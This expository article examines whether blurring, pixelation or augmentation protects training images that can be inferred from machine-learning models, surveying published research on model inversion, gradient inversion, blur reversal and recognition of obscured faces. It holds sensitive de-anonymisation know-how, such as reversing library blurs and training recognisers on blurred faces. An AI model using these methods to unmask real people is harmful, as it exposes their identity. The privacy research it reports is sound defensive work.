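# Blurring and augmentation as privacy protection for training samples inferred from machine-learning models

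## What are inferred training samples, and what could altering them protect?

A machine-learning model is a program that people build by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it gives the right answers on a collection of examples, called training data. These examples are often photographs of people, medical scans or private messages. An outsider can sometimes compute an approximation of a training example, or even a near-copy, without access to the dataset, although people usually assume that the data stays with whoever collected it when the model is released. The result is called an inferred training sample. Outsiders may compute it from the finished model, the updates that participants exchange while training it, or the images it generates.

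People who hold such images, or fear that others will obtain them, tend to use simple alterations. They blur or pixelate faces, crop pictures, mix several into one, or train on altered copies in the hope that less of the original ends up in the model. Whether this protects anyone depends on what they alter, when they alter it, and who the attacker is.

### A classifier for 500 employees

Suppose a company trains a face classifier on four badge photographs of each of its 500 employees. The camera at every entrance holds a copy of the model. When someone walks up, the model computes a score for each employee, and the door opens if one score is high enough. The company hires an auditor to check whether the model leaks information about the photographs. Using only the model, she recovers a face for each employee, many of them good enough for a colleague to recognise. She wants to publish the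 faces as evidence, but first blurs them all to protect the employees.

### How people get training images out of a model

The auditor's method is model inversion, a search for inputs that a trained model strongly associates with a given label. She starts with a face generator, a separate network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic face. She gives one of these faces to the classifier, reads the score for employee 217, computes how to change each number to raise that score, makes the changes, and repeats. The generator is her prior, meaning her advance knowledge of which images are likely. Without a prior, the search usually ends in something that looks like noise. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, ran this kind of search against an undefended classifier trained on FaceScrub, a public collection of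 photographs of 530 people. Under the standard attack, a separate face recogniser ranked the targeted person first for 82% of the recovered faces. After they changed the search's objective and made its steps ten times larger, the figure was 97%. These figures come from software and depend on which recogniser is used. For another of their models, the same saved images scored 43% with one recogniser and 90% with a second. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, stress that inversion yields images that resemble the training data but are not actual samples from it.

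Suppose instead that the photographs had never left the company's five branch offices. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends a central server only a gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the error on that data. Whoever runs the server can try to recover the data by gradient inversion, which starts with random noise, computes the gradient that the noise would have produced, and adjusts the noise until its gradient matches the real one. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that some layers need no such search. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one row of weights is the layer's input multiplied by the gradient for that row's bias (a constant added to the output), so dividing the first gradient by the second gives the input. The paper also recovered recognisable images from ordinary deep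 networks, including several from an update that averaged 100 pictures. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the main attacks and found that the realistic ones, which need nothing beyond the update, perform poorly. The bound on their error grows with the square root of both the number of images averaged and the image resolution, and the attacks are weaker still if each office trains for several steps before sending an update. Both papers' findings can be true if averaging protects most pictures but leaves a few exposed.

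Image-generating models can sometimes reproduce their training images. In the standard demonstration, from 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns text into pictures. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026), they selected the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates, generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, and looked for captions whose pictures kept coming out nearly the same. Out of 175 million pictures, they confirmed 94 training images, or 109 when they judged by eye. The yield was tiny, even with heavily duplicated images, but the pictures recovered were near-copies, which model inversion does not produce. Sharma and Martiniani's method needs no captions. They add some noise to an image, run the model to remove it, and repeat this for up to thousands of cycles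 until the picture settles. Many of the pictures on which Stable Diffusion 1.4 settled were training images, including stock photographs and brand watermarks.

Reconstruction from trained weights aims at the exact photographs, and works without prompts or intercepted updates. Haim and colleagues began from a theorem about simple networks that someone has trained for a long time to separate two classes. Up to scale, the final weights θ of such a network satisfy

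θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its class (+1 or −1), Φ the network's output, ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights, and λᵢ a non-negative number that is zero for every image except those closest to the boundary between the classes. The attacker knows θ, treats the images and the λᵢ as unknowns, and solves for them. A network usually has more weights than its training set has pixels, so there are more equations than unknowns. From networks trained on 500 small images, Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of close matches.

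Later work has questioned this route more than the others. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that when the training images do not span the whole space of possible images, infinitely many other sets satisfy the same equations, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one, and an attacker with no prior cannot tell which is real. The paper built such sets by merging two images into one or splitting one into two. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) likewise warns that under weak priors nothing guarantees that the solution is the true data. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), the route has so far been demonstrated on at most a few thousand examples and mostly on the simplest kind of network. The company's 2,000 photographs would be few enough, but its classifier would almost certainly be too complex, so the auditor is right to use inversion.

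### What could go wrong for employee 217

Someone recognising a face in the blurred gallery is one of four possible harms, and a defence against one may not reduce the others.

Reconstruction happens first. It is complete once somebody other than the company holds a copy or approximation of a training picture, with or without a name attached. In the employee case, that happens when the clear faces appear on the auditor's laptop. Blurring the copies she publishes limits who else sees the clear faces but does not undo the reconstruction.

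Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training set. For the door system, this reveals little, because the labels already amount to a staff list. If the company had trained the model only on employees enrolled in an alcohol programme, being in the training set would reveal a person's enrolment. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on EU data protection law, gives a milder example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), in which someone works out that a supposedly anonymous dataset includes Alex's data, and therefore that Alex belongs to a particular rowing club. An attacker of this kind already has a photograph of the person and wants to know only whether it was in the training set. Making faces harder to reconstruct does not necessarily hide this, and neither does blurring the gallery.

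Re-identification is the linking of a record or image to the particular person it shows or describes. Blurring a face can help prevent this, but other details may still identify the person. A caption such as "night shift, Leeds depot, joined 1998" could be enough for anyone who works there. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, warn that both people and machines may be able to infer identity from pictures with obscured faces, presumably from cues such as height and clothing. Conversely, even a perfectly sharp reconstruction of a stranger does not re-identify them until someone finds a match for it.

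European law builds on this last idea, which it calls identifiability. Under the EDPB's guidelines, which are still a draft for consultation, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. A name is only one way of doing so. Information about a person is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying them, by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant in reality.

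Under that test, the auditor must consider whether a passer-by would recognise employee 217, and also whether the employee's manager would with the staff directory open, since the manager poses a greater risk.

The last harm is the inference of a sensitive attribute, meaning a fact about someone's health, religion or origins. A heavily blurred head may still show the colour and outline of a headscarf. If the caption tells the reader who is pictured, the blur hides only an identity the reader already knows. An attacker does not always need a picture. Geiping and colleagues point to earlier work that retrieves attributes from shared updates, such as whether the person in a photograph wears a hat, and they consider this easier than recovering the image.

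### Where a transformation can act

The company, its offices or the auditor could step in at three points, and "blurring" may refer to any of them.

Developers can alter the data before training. Yang and colleagues did this to the ImageNet challenge dataset, a benchmark for object recognition. Only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people, but many of its images include bystanders. Using a face detector and then paid annotators, they found 562,626 faces in 243,198 of its 1.43 million images, and blurred or covered them. Recognition accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points with blurring and by at most one point when the faces were completely covered. They wanted to protect people who had never agreed to appear in a public dataset, not to stop attacks on models, and they state that the method carries no formal guarantee of privacy. Accuracy falls so little because a model can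 recognise a husky without seeing the face of the person walking it. The company's classifier, however, has to tell faces apart, so any blur strong enough to hide employee 217 from an attacker is likely to hide much of what the camera needs as well.

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each example, such as flipped, cropped, blurred, partly erased or mixed versions. Developers do it mainly so that the model performs better on pictures it was not trained on. Some also hoped it would protect privacy, reasoning that a model fitted to many variants of a photograph should be tied less closely to any one of them.

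Participants in joint training can alter what they share. For example, hospitals that want a common model but may not pool their patients' scans can make their updates reveal less by averaging over more images, training for several steps between messages, or adding noise. Guo and colleagues recommend the first two, and also that each participant check that the server has not tampered with the model. Noise is the main tool for achieving differential privacy (DP), a proven limit on how much one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. In private training, developers usually cap the size of each example's gradient and then add random noise. A single company that holds all its photographs in one place can also use this method.

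Finally, someone can alter an inferred sample before showing it to anyone. The auditor plans to do this because she wants to convince readers of her result without exposing the staff. Gaussian blur, the usual choice, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving closer ones more weight.

Some medical diagnostic systems explain a decision by showing the doctor similar cases, so one patient's images appear during another patient's appointment. These images are stored scans, not reconstructions, but they raise the same question about release. Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, tested several ways of disguising such images on iris photographs from a database of 115 patients, some of whom had glaucoma. They shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, altered them, and gave them to two networks trained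 on the unaltered pictures, one to identify the patient and one to detect the disease. The disease score in the table is the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| What the doctor would see | Patient correctly named | Glaucoma detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 90% | 88% |
| Blur, 3-pixel window | 69% | 88% |
| Blur, 9-pixel window | 32% | 77% |
| Blur, 21-pixel window | 19% | 33% |
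| Average of 12 patients' images | 1% | 33% |
| Another patient's identity swapped in, same disease status | 2% | 76% |

Blur neither hides patients' identities well nor keeps the images useful for detecting glaucoma. With the widest blur window, about a third of the image's width, the first network still identified the patient in 19% of images, far above chance. At that setting, the second network's plain accuracy was 76%, no better than answering "no glaucoma" every time, since about three quarters of the images show none. The first network had trained only on sharp images, so an attacker could probably identify the patient in more than 19% of images.

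Swapping in another patient's identity appears to protect the original patient much better, but it exposes the other patient. The recogniser identified the replacement patient in 78% of those images. In *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, Montenegro and Cardoso (2023) later proposed using synthetic identities instead, which at least avoids exposing a second patient.

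Blurring a released sample, however well it is done, changes only that image and not the model it came from. After the auditor publishes her blurred gallery, anyone who copies the weights from a door camera and has a face generator can run the same search and get the faces without the blur. They would also know from her report that the search works. Blurring the published samples doesn't make the model legally anonymous either. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) said that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that the model is not anonymous if someone could obtain personal data from them by means reasonably likely to be used.

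The blur matters more if outsiders never get access to the model. If the company takes down the cameras, secures the weights and lets the auditor destroy her clear copies, outsiders have only the blurred faces and whatever they already know about the staff. Employee 217's privacy then depends on how much of a face remains after the averaging.

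## How much of an image survives blurring or pixelation?

The blurred images in the auditor's report look like smudges, but a determined reader could save them and recover much of their content with the right calculation. This is possible because a blur spreads the content of each pixel over its neighbours. Pixelation and solid covers discard content that no calculation on the file alone can restore.

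The easiest disguises to undo are those that only move pixels around. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces So How Do We Protect People Now* (Tech Policy Press), image forensics specialist Hany Farid describes a serious criminal who, nearly 20 years earlier, had posted photographs online after twisting the face into a spiral in Photoshop. Someone used the same program to reverse the twist, and the picture led to an arrest. Blur is harder to undo because it mixes pixels together, so an attacker needs algebra to reverse it.

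### How blur fades detail

Along a single row of pixels, the weighted average behind a Gaussian blur is

yᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ xᵢ₊ⱼ

where x is the original row, y the blurred one, and wⱼ the weight for a pixel j places away. Mathematicians call this operation convolution and the list of weights the kernel. The weights follow a bell curve, exp(−j²/2σ²), scaled so that they add up to 1. The number σ, the standard deviation, sets how far the blur reaches.

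Any picture is also a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. A Gaussian blur leaves every stripe where it was and only fades it. Stripes that repeat every p pixels keep the fraction

exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

of their contrast. With σ = 2, stripes 20 pixels apart keep 82%, stripes 10 pixels apart 45%, and stripes 4 pixels apart 0.7%. The shading of a cheek gets through, while eyelashes almost vanish.

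An exponential never reaches zero, so the blur never removes a pattern completely. Someone with the exact blurred values could recover the original by splitting them into striped patterns, dividing each pattern by the fraction it had kept, and adding the results. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland give the general rule for a blur written as a matrix A that turns the sharp image x into the blurred image b. The matrix shrinks different patterns by different factors, called its singular values, and if none is zero, x = A⁻¹b.

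In practice, an ordinary image file rounds the blurred values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, which shifts each pixel by up to half a unit. At σ = 2, stripes 4 pixels apart that once ran from black to white differ by less than two units after blurring. Restoring their contrast means dividing by 0.007, which enlarges the rounding error about 140 times. Stripes 2 pixels apart keep a few billionths of their contrast, and rounding erases them.

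For this reason, Nagy and O'Leary, in *Image Deblurring*, warn that solving the equations directly usually fails. They recommend regularisation, which accepts a slightly soft picture in exchange for stability. In the best-known version, the computer looks for the image f that minimises

‖g − Kf‖² + α²‖f‖²

where g is the blurred image, K the blur, and α a number that penalises extreme solutions. A pattern of which the blur kept the fraction h then comes back at h²/(h² + α²) of its true strength. With α = 0.05, the 10-pixel stripes return almost in full and the 4-pixel stripes at about 2%. The attacker loses the eyelashes but doesn't drown the cheek in magnified rounding errors.

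Some blurs remove certain patterns completely. A box blur, which averages neighbouring pixels with equal weights, turns stripes spaced exactly one box width apart into flat grey. A camera blurs a moving object in the same way while its shutter stays open. To avoid this loss, Raskar, Agrawal and Tumblin (2006), in *Coded Exposure Photography*, opened and closed the shutter irregularly during the exposure, which produced a blur that a computer could reliably undo.

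### Four pixels

Suppose a row of four grey pixels has brightness 10, 200, 10 and 10, and the last pixel is treated as next to the first so that every pixel has two neighbours. A blur with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 changes the second pixel to 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 200 + 0.2 × 10 = 124, and the whole row to 48, 124, 48, 10.

This blur leaves the average brightness unchanged, keeps 60% of any pattern that repeats every four pixels, and keeps 20% of any pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. None of these fractions is zero, so only one row could have produced 48, 124, 48, 10. Another weighted sum undoes the blur, with weight 7/3 on the pixel itself, −1 on each neighbour and 2/3 on the pixel opposite. The original value of the second pixel is therefore 7/3 × 124 − 48 − 48 + 2/3 × 10 = 200.

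The absolute values of these weights add up to 5, so an error in the blurred values can grow at most fivefold. Rounding the blurred values to whole numbers would change a recovered pixel by at most 2.5. Even if the software rounded to the nearest ten and stored 50, 120, 50, 10, the same weighted sum would give roughly 20, 187, 20, 3, and the bright pixel would still be obvious.

Slightly heavier weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 remove the alternating pattern completely. The rows 10, 200, 10, 10 and 20, 190, 20, 0 both become 57.5, 105, 57.5, 10, and nobody can tell from the result which was the original. The attacker still loses very little, because brightness cannot fall below zero and the second pixel must therefore have been between 190 and 210.

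Pixelating the original row in pairs gives 105, 105, 10, 10. The row 200, 10, 10, 10 gives the same result, and so does any other row whose first two pixels add up to 210 and whose last two add up to 20. If pixel values are whole numbers, 4,431 rows give this result. The bright pixel may have been first or second, or there may have been two medium ones.

The protection weakens if the attacker also sees the same row on a different grid, as happens in a video when a face moves. If the pairs shift by one place, the block values become 10, 105, 105, 10. Only 21 of the 4,431 rows fit both versions, and in all of them the second pixel is between 190 and 210. *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that recovered pixelated video from several frames. An auditor who printed the same recovered face on two different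 grids would weaken the protection in the same way.

### What image software computes

Widely used programs only approximate a Gaussian blur. In Pillow, the standard image library for Python, the GaussianBlur function runs a sequence of "extended box filters", according to Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageFilter*.

Gwosdek, Grewenig and colleagues explain the appeal of box filtering in *Theoretical Foundations of Gaussian Convolution by Extended Box Filtering*. A box filter replaces each pixel with the equally weighted average of a window around it. A program can keep a running total along each row, adding the pixel that enters the window and subtracting the one that leaves, so a wide blur takes no more computation than a narrow one. Repeating the average several times approximates a Gaussian blur. Whole-pixel windows can match only certain values of σ, the Gaussian's standard deviation,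 so the extended filter gives the pixels at either end of the window a fractional weight. On a 512 by 512 photograph with σ = 25, a direct Gaussian took 148 milliseconds on their test machine and five extended passes took 43.

Approximating a Gaussian blur with repeated box averages removes some spatial frequencies completely, which a true Gaussian does not. Three averages over nine pixels match a Gaussian with σ of about 4.5, but they erase stripes nine pixels apart, where the Gaussian would leave 0.8% of the contrast. An attacker loses little information from this, because the Gaussian would have made those stripes nearly invisible anyway. Rounding between the passes hinders the attacker more, because the blur is then no longer a pure weighted sum and the textbook inverse no longer applies exactly.

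### Running the blur backwards

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) showed how to get around this in *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta. They assumed an attacker who knows the exact blurring code, including how it rounds and treats the edges of the picture. The attacker also knows the settings, the mask that marks the blurred region, and how the program joined the blurred and sharp parts. The researchers deliberately made these assumptions generous to the attacker to test the blur itself in the worst case.

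The assumptions hold for some releases. Yang and colleagues published their code and face annotations along with the face-blurred version of ImageNet. Their method blurs the whole image, blurs the mask to avoid a hard edge, and uses the softened mask to blend the blurred and sharp versions. The published image therefore contains a little of the sharp face near the edge of the mask.

The attack is a search. If y is the published image and G(x, p) is the blurring program applied to image x with settings p, the attacker looks for

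x* = argmin ‖y − G(x, p)‖

which is the image that, once blurred, comes closest to the published one. The search starts from random noise, blurs it, compares the result with y, computes how to change each pixel to shrink the difference, and repeats this 5,000 times. Gradient inversion works in the same way, with a model's gradient where this attack has a blur.

To compute those changes, Mahloujifar and colleagues needed a version of the PIL library's blur that they could differentiate, because the original is written in C and doesn't provide derivatives. PIL builds a short row and a short column of weights from the chosen radius, extends the picture by reflecting it at the edges, and makes three passes along the rows and three along the columns, rounding after each. They rebuilt all of this in PyTorch, a toolkit for training neural networks. A tiny change in a number usually leaves its rounded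 value the same, so the true derivative of the rounding step is zero and gives the search no direction. They set it to 1 instead. They also copied the equal-weights blur in OpenCV, another common library, and the blending recipe used for ImageNet.

For a few demonstration faces, the search was run 30 times from different starting noise and the results were averaged. A plausible explanation for why averaging helps is that patterns the blur has nearly erased barely affect the comparison, so the search leaves them as random noise. That noise differs from run to run and mostly cancels in the average, while the recovered patterns remain.

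The search fails on pixelated images because too many images fit. Every image with the same block averages as the published picture, including the published picture itself, is a perfect solution. The search can find one of them at once, but nothing favors the real one. Covering a region with a solid black box, which Mahloujifar and colleagues call cropping, is the extreme case, because the box is the same whatever was underneath.

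### Before and after

The researchers measured recognition on text rather than on the restored faces, because testing the faces would have meant identifying real people. They used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), and photographs of licence plates. For each, they compared how accurately a program trained on clear images could read the obscured pictures and the restored ones. On clear images, the digit-reading programs score 98.8% for MNIST and 94.49% for SVHN.

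On single digits, "light" blur means a radius of one tenth of the image's diagonal, the setting Yang and colleagues used for ImageNet faces, and "heavy" means one seventh. On plates, the radii are one fiftieth and one fortieth. Although these fractions are much smaller, a plate holds a whole row of characters, so the blur relative to each character is probably only somewhat lighter than on the digits. The last column of the table shows results for a different attack, which the researchers could not run on plates because they lacked labelled characters.

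| Images | How obscured | Read correctly, obscured | Read correctly, after reversal | Read by a classifier trained on obscured images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence plates | Light blur | 35% | 88% | – |
| | Heavy blur | 26% | 60% | – |
| | 4 × 4 blocks | 24.6% | 24.6% | – |
| | One block | 22% | 22% | – |
| House numbers | Light blur | 56.77% | 84.22% | 84% |
| | Heavy blur | 29.57% | 55.41% | 72% |
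| | 4 × 4 blocks | 25.87% | 25.88% | 55.07% |
| | One block | 19.55% | 19.56% | 19.58% |
| Handwritten digits | Light blur | 47.8% | 79.82% | 97.58% |
| | Heavy blur | 12.94% | 58.82% | 95.75% |
| | 4 × 4 blocks | 23.5% | 23.43% | 83.54% |
| | One block | 5.61% | 5.58% | 22.06% |

Reversal made every blurred set far easier to read but did not help with the pixelated ones. The effect was clearest on the heavily blurred handwritten digits, where the reader did little better than guessing among ten digits before reversal and got more than half right afterward.

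Such images would pass a test based on looks, like the one proposed in *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Raynal, Achanta and Humbert, 2020). Raynal and colleagues asked people which altered pictures they could still make out, found two image-quality scores that agreed with the answers, and set thresholds beyond which neither people nor Google's image recogniser could tell what a picture showed. This test measures what a viewer can see, which is less than the file contains. Raynal and colleagues consider blurring alone ineffective and combine it with mixing several images together.

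The plate figures need a correction before they can be compared with the rest. The plate reader scores 22% even when the plate is one flat block of colour with no visible characters. Mahloujifar and colleagues suspect that it learned the fixed structure of European plates and uses it to guess. If 22% is treated as zero, the reader recovered almost nothing from heavily blurred plates, and reversing the blur raised its score about halfway to perfect. The house-number reader has a similar floor. About a fifth of the test digits are ones, so a program that always answered "1" would match the reader's score on a single block.

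### What the blocks still give away

The unchanged figures for pixelation show only that this search cannot restore the picture. They do not show that the blocks are unreadable.

For the last column of the table, Mahloujifar and colleagues used a recognition attack, which skips restoration. They trained a classifier on obscured digits with the correct labels, then tested it on new digits obscured in the same way. On handwritten digits reduced to a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, the classifier got 83.54% right, compared with about 23% for the ordinary reader both before and after reversal. Sixteen shades of grey are usually enough to identify a digit, though too few to redraw it. With a 2 by 2 grid, accuracy fell to 51.16%. With a single block it was still 22.06%, about twice what guessing would achieve, presumably because a 1 uses less ink than an 8 and so has a different average brightness.

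Pixelation hid house numbers much better than handwritten digits. House numbers come in many colours, fonts and lighting conditions, and 2 by 2 blocks cut the classifier's accuracy to 23.82%, only a few points above always answering "1". Mahloujifar and colleagues treat house numbers as the realistic case and handwritten digits as a toy one. Adding random noise to the blocks, an idea from *Differential Privacy for Image Publication*, made little further difference at the low level they tried.

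In this test too, blur protected images less than pixelation. The trained classifier correctly identified 95.75% of heavily blurred handwritten digits, compared with 58.82% for reversing the blur. An attacker who has labelled examples therefore does not need to restore the picture, and depends less on having an exact copy of the blurring program.

All of the pixelation results concern very coarse grids. On a licence plate, a 4 by 4 grid leaves four columns for a whole row of characters, so nobody can read it. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that earlier researchers who managed to read pixelated text mostly worked with finer grids. Software for disguising faces may also use finer grids. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a collection of such tools, classes blur, pixelation and solid covers as "naive" methods, and pixelates with 16-pixel blocks by default. On a face 256 pixels wide, that makes 256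 blocks, 16 times as many as the finest grid in the Meta tests. The number of blocks across the face matters more than their size in pixels, so a default that hides a small face in the background may not hide a portrait.

### What it costs to train on obscured pictures

People choose blur over a black box partly because they expect models to learn better from it. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a standard network on versions of ImageNet that differed in how faces were treated. Its accuracy was 75.85% with untouched faces, 75.36% with each face replaced by its average colour, 75.09% with black boxes and 74.98% with blur.

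They also trained a larger model, MetaCLIP, on 2.1 billion captioned images and tested it on unaltered pictures. It scored 64.83% on ImageNet when trained with either untouched or one-colour faces, and 64.35% with blurred ones. Scores fell somewhat more for models that locate objects and people in a scene. On one measure of pose estimation, which matches pixels to points on the body, the score fell from 63.5 to 61.7 with blur, 61.2 with one-colour faces and 61.0 with black boxes.

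Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that blur is the most useful of these treatments, but their figures support this only for pose estimation. On ImageNet, blur reduced accuracy the most. They also found that MetaCLIP recognised traffic signs 3.46 points better after training on blurred faces. Recognising a traffic sign hardly depends on faces, so the gain probably comes from chance differences between training runs, and a half-point difference between two treatments is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Yang and colleagues found instead that solid covers reduced ImageNet accuracy slightly more than blur did. For ordinary object recognition, neither study gives a strong reason to prefer blur to a one-colour block, which is much harder to undo.

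### From licence plates to faces

A digit has only ten possible values and thick strokes. A face may belong to any of thousands of people, and the differences between two people can be slight, so an image clear enough to read a digit may not be clear enough to identify a person. A colleague who knows that the gallery shows the company's 500 staff has far fewer candidates to consider. The Meta results show that blurring leaves recoverable detail in the file, but not how often that detail would identify someone.

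The attacker in those tests also had an exact copy of the blurring program. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) tests whether users of an image-generating service who receive only blurred previews could sharpen them with existing restoration tools. The generator itself produces these previews, so an attacker has no simple blurring function to copy. Two of the tools barely improved on the blurred images. The best, DiffBIR, raised two standard measures of closeness to the original by 4.39% and 1.76%, and the pictures stayed visibly blurred. The test measured picture quality, however, and a poor picture can still show who is in it.

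Keeping the settings secret offers less protection for ordinary blur, because a few programs account for most blurring and an attacker can try different settings until the result looks right. Zhai and colleagues built a tool that estimates the width of the blur kernel from a blurred face, with an average error of less than one pixel.

Zhai and colleagues also seem to contradict the Meta study. They call the information lost to blurring irreversible, while Mahloujifar and colleagues write that blurring keeps almost all the information about a face. Both can be right, depending on how heavy the blur is and how the program stores the result. A true Gaussian blur loses nothing until its output is rounded. In an ordinary image file, where values are rounded, the detail that survives depends on σ, the standard deviation of the blur. The heavy blur that Zhai and colleagues tested has a kernel 81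 pixels wide, which gives σ = 12.5 under the rule that PyTorch and OpenCV use. At that setting, stripes 25 pixels apart keep 0.7% of their contrast, and anything much finer disappears in the rounding, so a search like the one in the Meta study could not recover it. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless matched 95.9% of such faces to the right person when the attacker's database held other photographs of the same people. They used a generator that fills in missing detail from what it has learned about faces.

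## Can a person be recognised from an image that stays blurred?

Someone who opens the auditor's gallery may only need to identify employee 217 from the blurred picture. This is easier than restoring the detail that the blur destroyed, because it only requires that blurred pictures of one employee differ consistently from blurred pictures of the others. How well it works depends mainly on how many people the picture could show, how heavily the publisher obscured it, and which photographs the attacker already has.

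### Comparing a suspected photograph

An attacker who has the original picture, or a few candidates for it, can obscure each one as the publisher did and see which result matches the published image. Pixelation in pairs turned the row 10, 200, 10, 10 into 105, 105, 10, 10. Since 4,431 rows give that result, the original can't be recovered from the pixelated row alone. Suppose, though, the attacker knows that the original was 10, 200, 10, 10; 150, 100, 20, 0; or 60, 90, 40, 20. Pixelated, these become 105, 105, 10, 10; 125, 125, 10, 10; and 75, 75, 30, 30, and only the first matches the published row.

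The near-copies that image generators sometimes produce are vulnerable to this test because the original photograph is often still on the web. The auditor's faces are less vulnerable because inversion does not return the badge photographs themselves, so the attacker has to rely on the closest match.

Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, ran the comparison on 200 people from FERET, a US Army collection of portraits of volunteers. Their recogniser was Eigenfaces, an early method that describes each face by how it differs from the average face, then picks the known face with the closest description. Guessing would have been right 0.5% of the time. When they compared disguised faces with clear ones, a bar over the eyes cut recognition to 2% and a T-shaped mask over the eyes and nose cut it to 1%. They then put the same disguise on the known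 faces and retrained the recogniser on those, which they called parrot recognition, and both figures rose to 100%. Recognition of pixelated faces was 99% before the retraining and 100% after. Only blacking out the whole face prevented recognition, with a rate of 0% both times.

Those perfect scores came from a comparison that used the same photograph of each person on both sides. Newton and colleagues did this on purpose, so that the weaknesses of the recognisers of the day would not make a disguise look better than it was. The test shows that the disguises failed to hide which photograph lay underneath, but it doesn't measure how often a disguised person could be recognised in a new photograph.

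Two years later, in *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification*, Gross, Airoldi and colleagues did use different photographs of each person, comparing Gaussian-blurred faces with clear ones from 833 FERET volunteers. Recognition was still almost perfect when the blur had a standard deviation of 14, and about 70% at 25. The shared background and lighting in FERET's portraits probably helped, because blurring preserves broad shading, which Eigenfaces relies on heavily.

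### Training on blurred faces

The attacker usually has other photographs of the candidates, but not the original of the obscured one. Those are enough for the recognition attack that Mahloujifar and colleagues ran on digits, with people's names as the labels instead. The attacker collects several photographs of everyone the picture might show, obscures them the same way the publisher did, and trains a classifier on the copies. The attacker then gives the classifier the released picture and takes the name with the highest score. The attacker doesn't have to work out which traces of a face survive the blur, because the classifier learns them during training.

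The attacker also does not need the blurring program itself. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) treated YouTube's face blur as a black box. They took a public set of 40 people with ten portraits each, turned the portraits into videos, uploaded them, switched on the blur and downloaded the results. They used eight portraits of each person for training and two for testing. The researchers could not recognise anyone in the blurred images by eye. Their network identified the right person 57.75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing and 95% on the clear portraits. The right person was among its top five guesses 85.75% of the time.

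They also pixelated FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities, in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which reduced each face to a 14 by 14 grid. The network identified 57.56% of the pixelated faces, compared with 75.49% of the clear ones and 0.19% by guessing. It sorted small pictures of vehicles and animals into ten categories with 31.81% accuracy when each picture was reduced to four blocks of colour. For handwritten digits on a 4 by 4 grid, accuracy was 83.42%, almost exactly what Mahloujifar and colleagues found with their own classifier nine years later.

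McPherson and colleagues illustrate the danger with a newspaper photograph of a police raid on a drug gang, in which the officers' faces are pixelated in blocks of about 12 pixels. They argue that the 16-pixel blocks in their own tests hide more, and their network still recognised faces. But the larger blocks hide more only if the officers' faces are as large as the test faces, which were 224 pixels across.

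In *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*, Hao, Güera and colleagues (2019) tested how the attacker's preparation affects recognition, again using FaceScrub, with faces 128 pixels across. One attacker trained only on clear faces, another also trained on faces obscured by methods other than the one tested, and the best prepared trained on faces obscured by the same method at the same setting. The table gives the share of faces that one of their two networks named correctly; guessing would score about 0.2%.

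| Disguise | Trained on clear faces | Also trained on other disguises | Also trained on the same disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Blur, 5-pixel window | 78.7% | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| Blur, 35-pixel window | 0.7% | 15.2% | 81.1% |
| Pixelation, 5-pixel blocks | 5.5% | 40.8% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation, 15-pixel blocks | 0.4% | 0.8% | 65.1% |
| Pixelation, 35-pixel blocks | 0.4% | 0.4% | 37.3% |

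A company that tested its heaviest blur with an off-the-shelf face recogniser would see a recognition rate of 0.7% and publish the pictures. An attacker who has prepared for blurred pictures reaches 81.1% on the same ones. Widening the blur from 5 pixels to 35 lowered that attacker's rate by only eight percentage points, while the same increase in block size lowered it by fifty.

The last figure in the table is surprising. Blocks of 35 pixels leave only nine colours per face, yet the network picked the right celebrity out of 530 more than a third of the time. The photographs may partly explain this. Hao and colleagues trained on about 120 per person, and FaceScrub's photographs come from online articles, so some test pictures were probably taken at the same event as a training picture, with the same lighting and hair. The network may have recognised the occasion as much as the face. Few employees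 have 120 labelled photographs in circulation, and the results would probably be worse for someone with only five.

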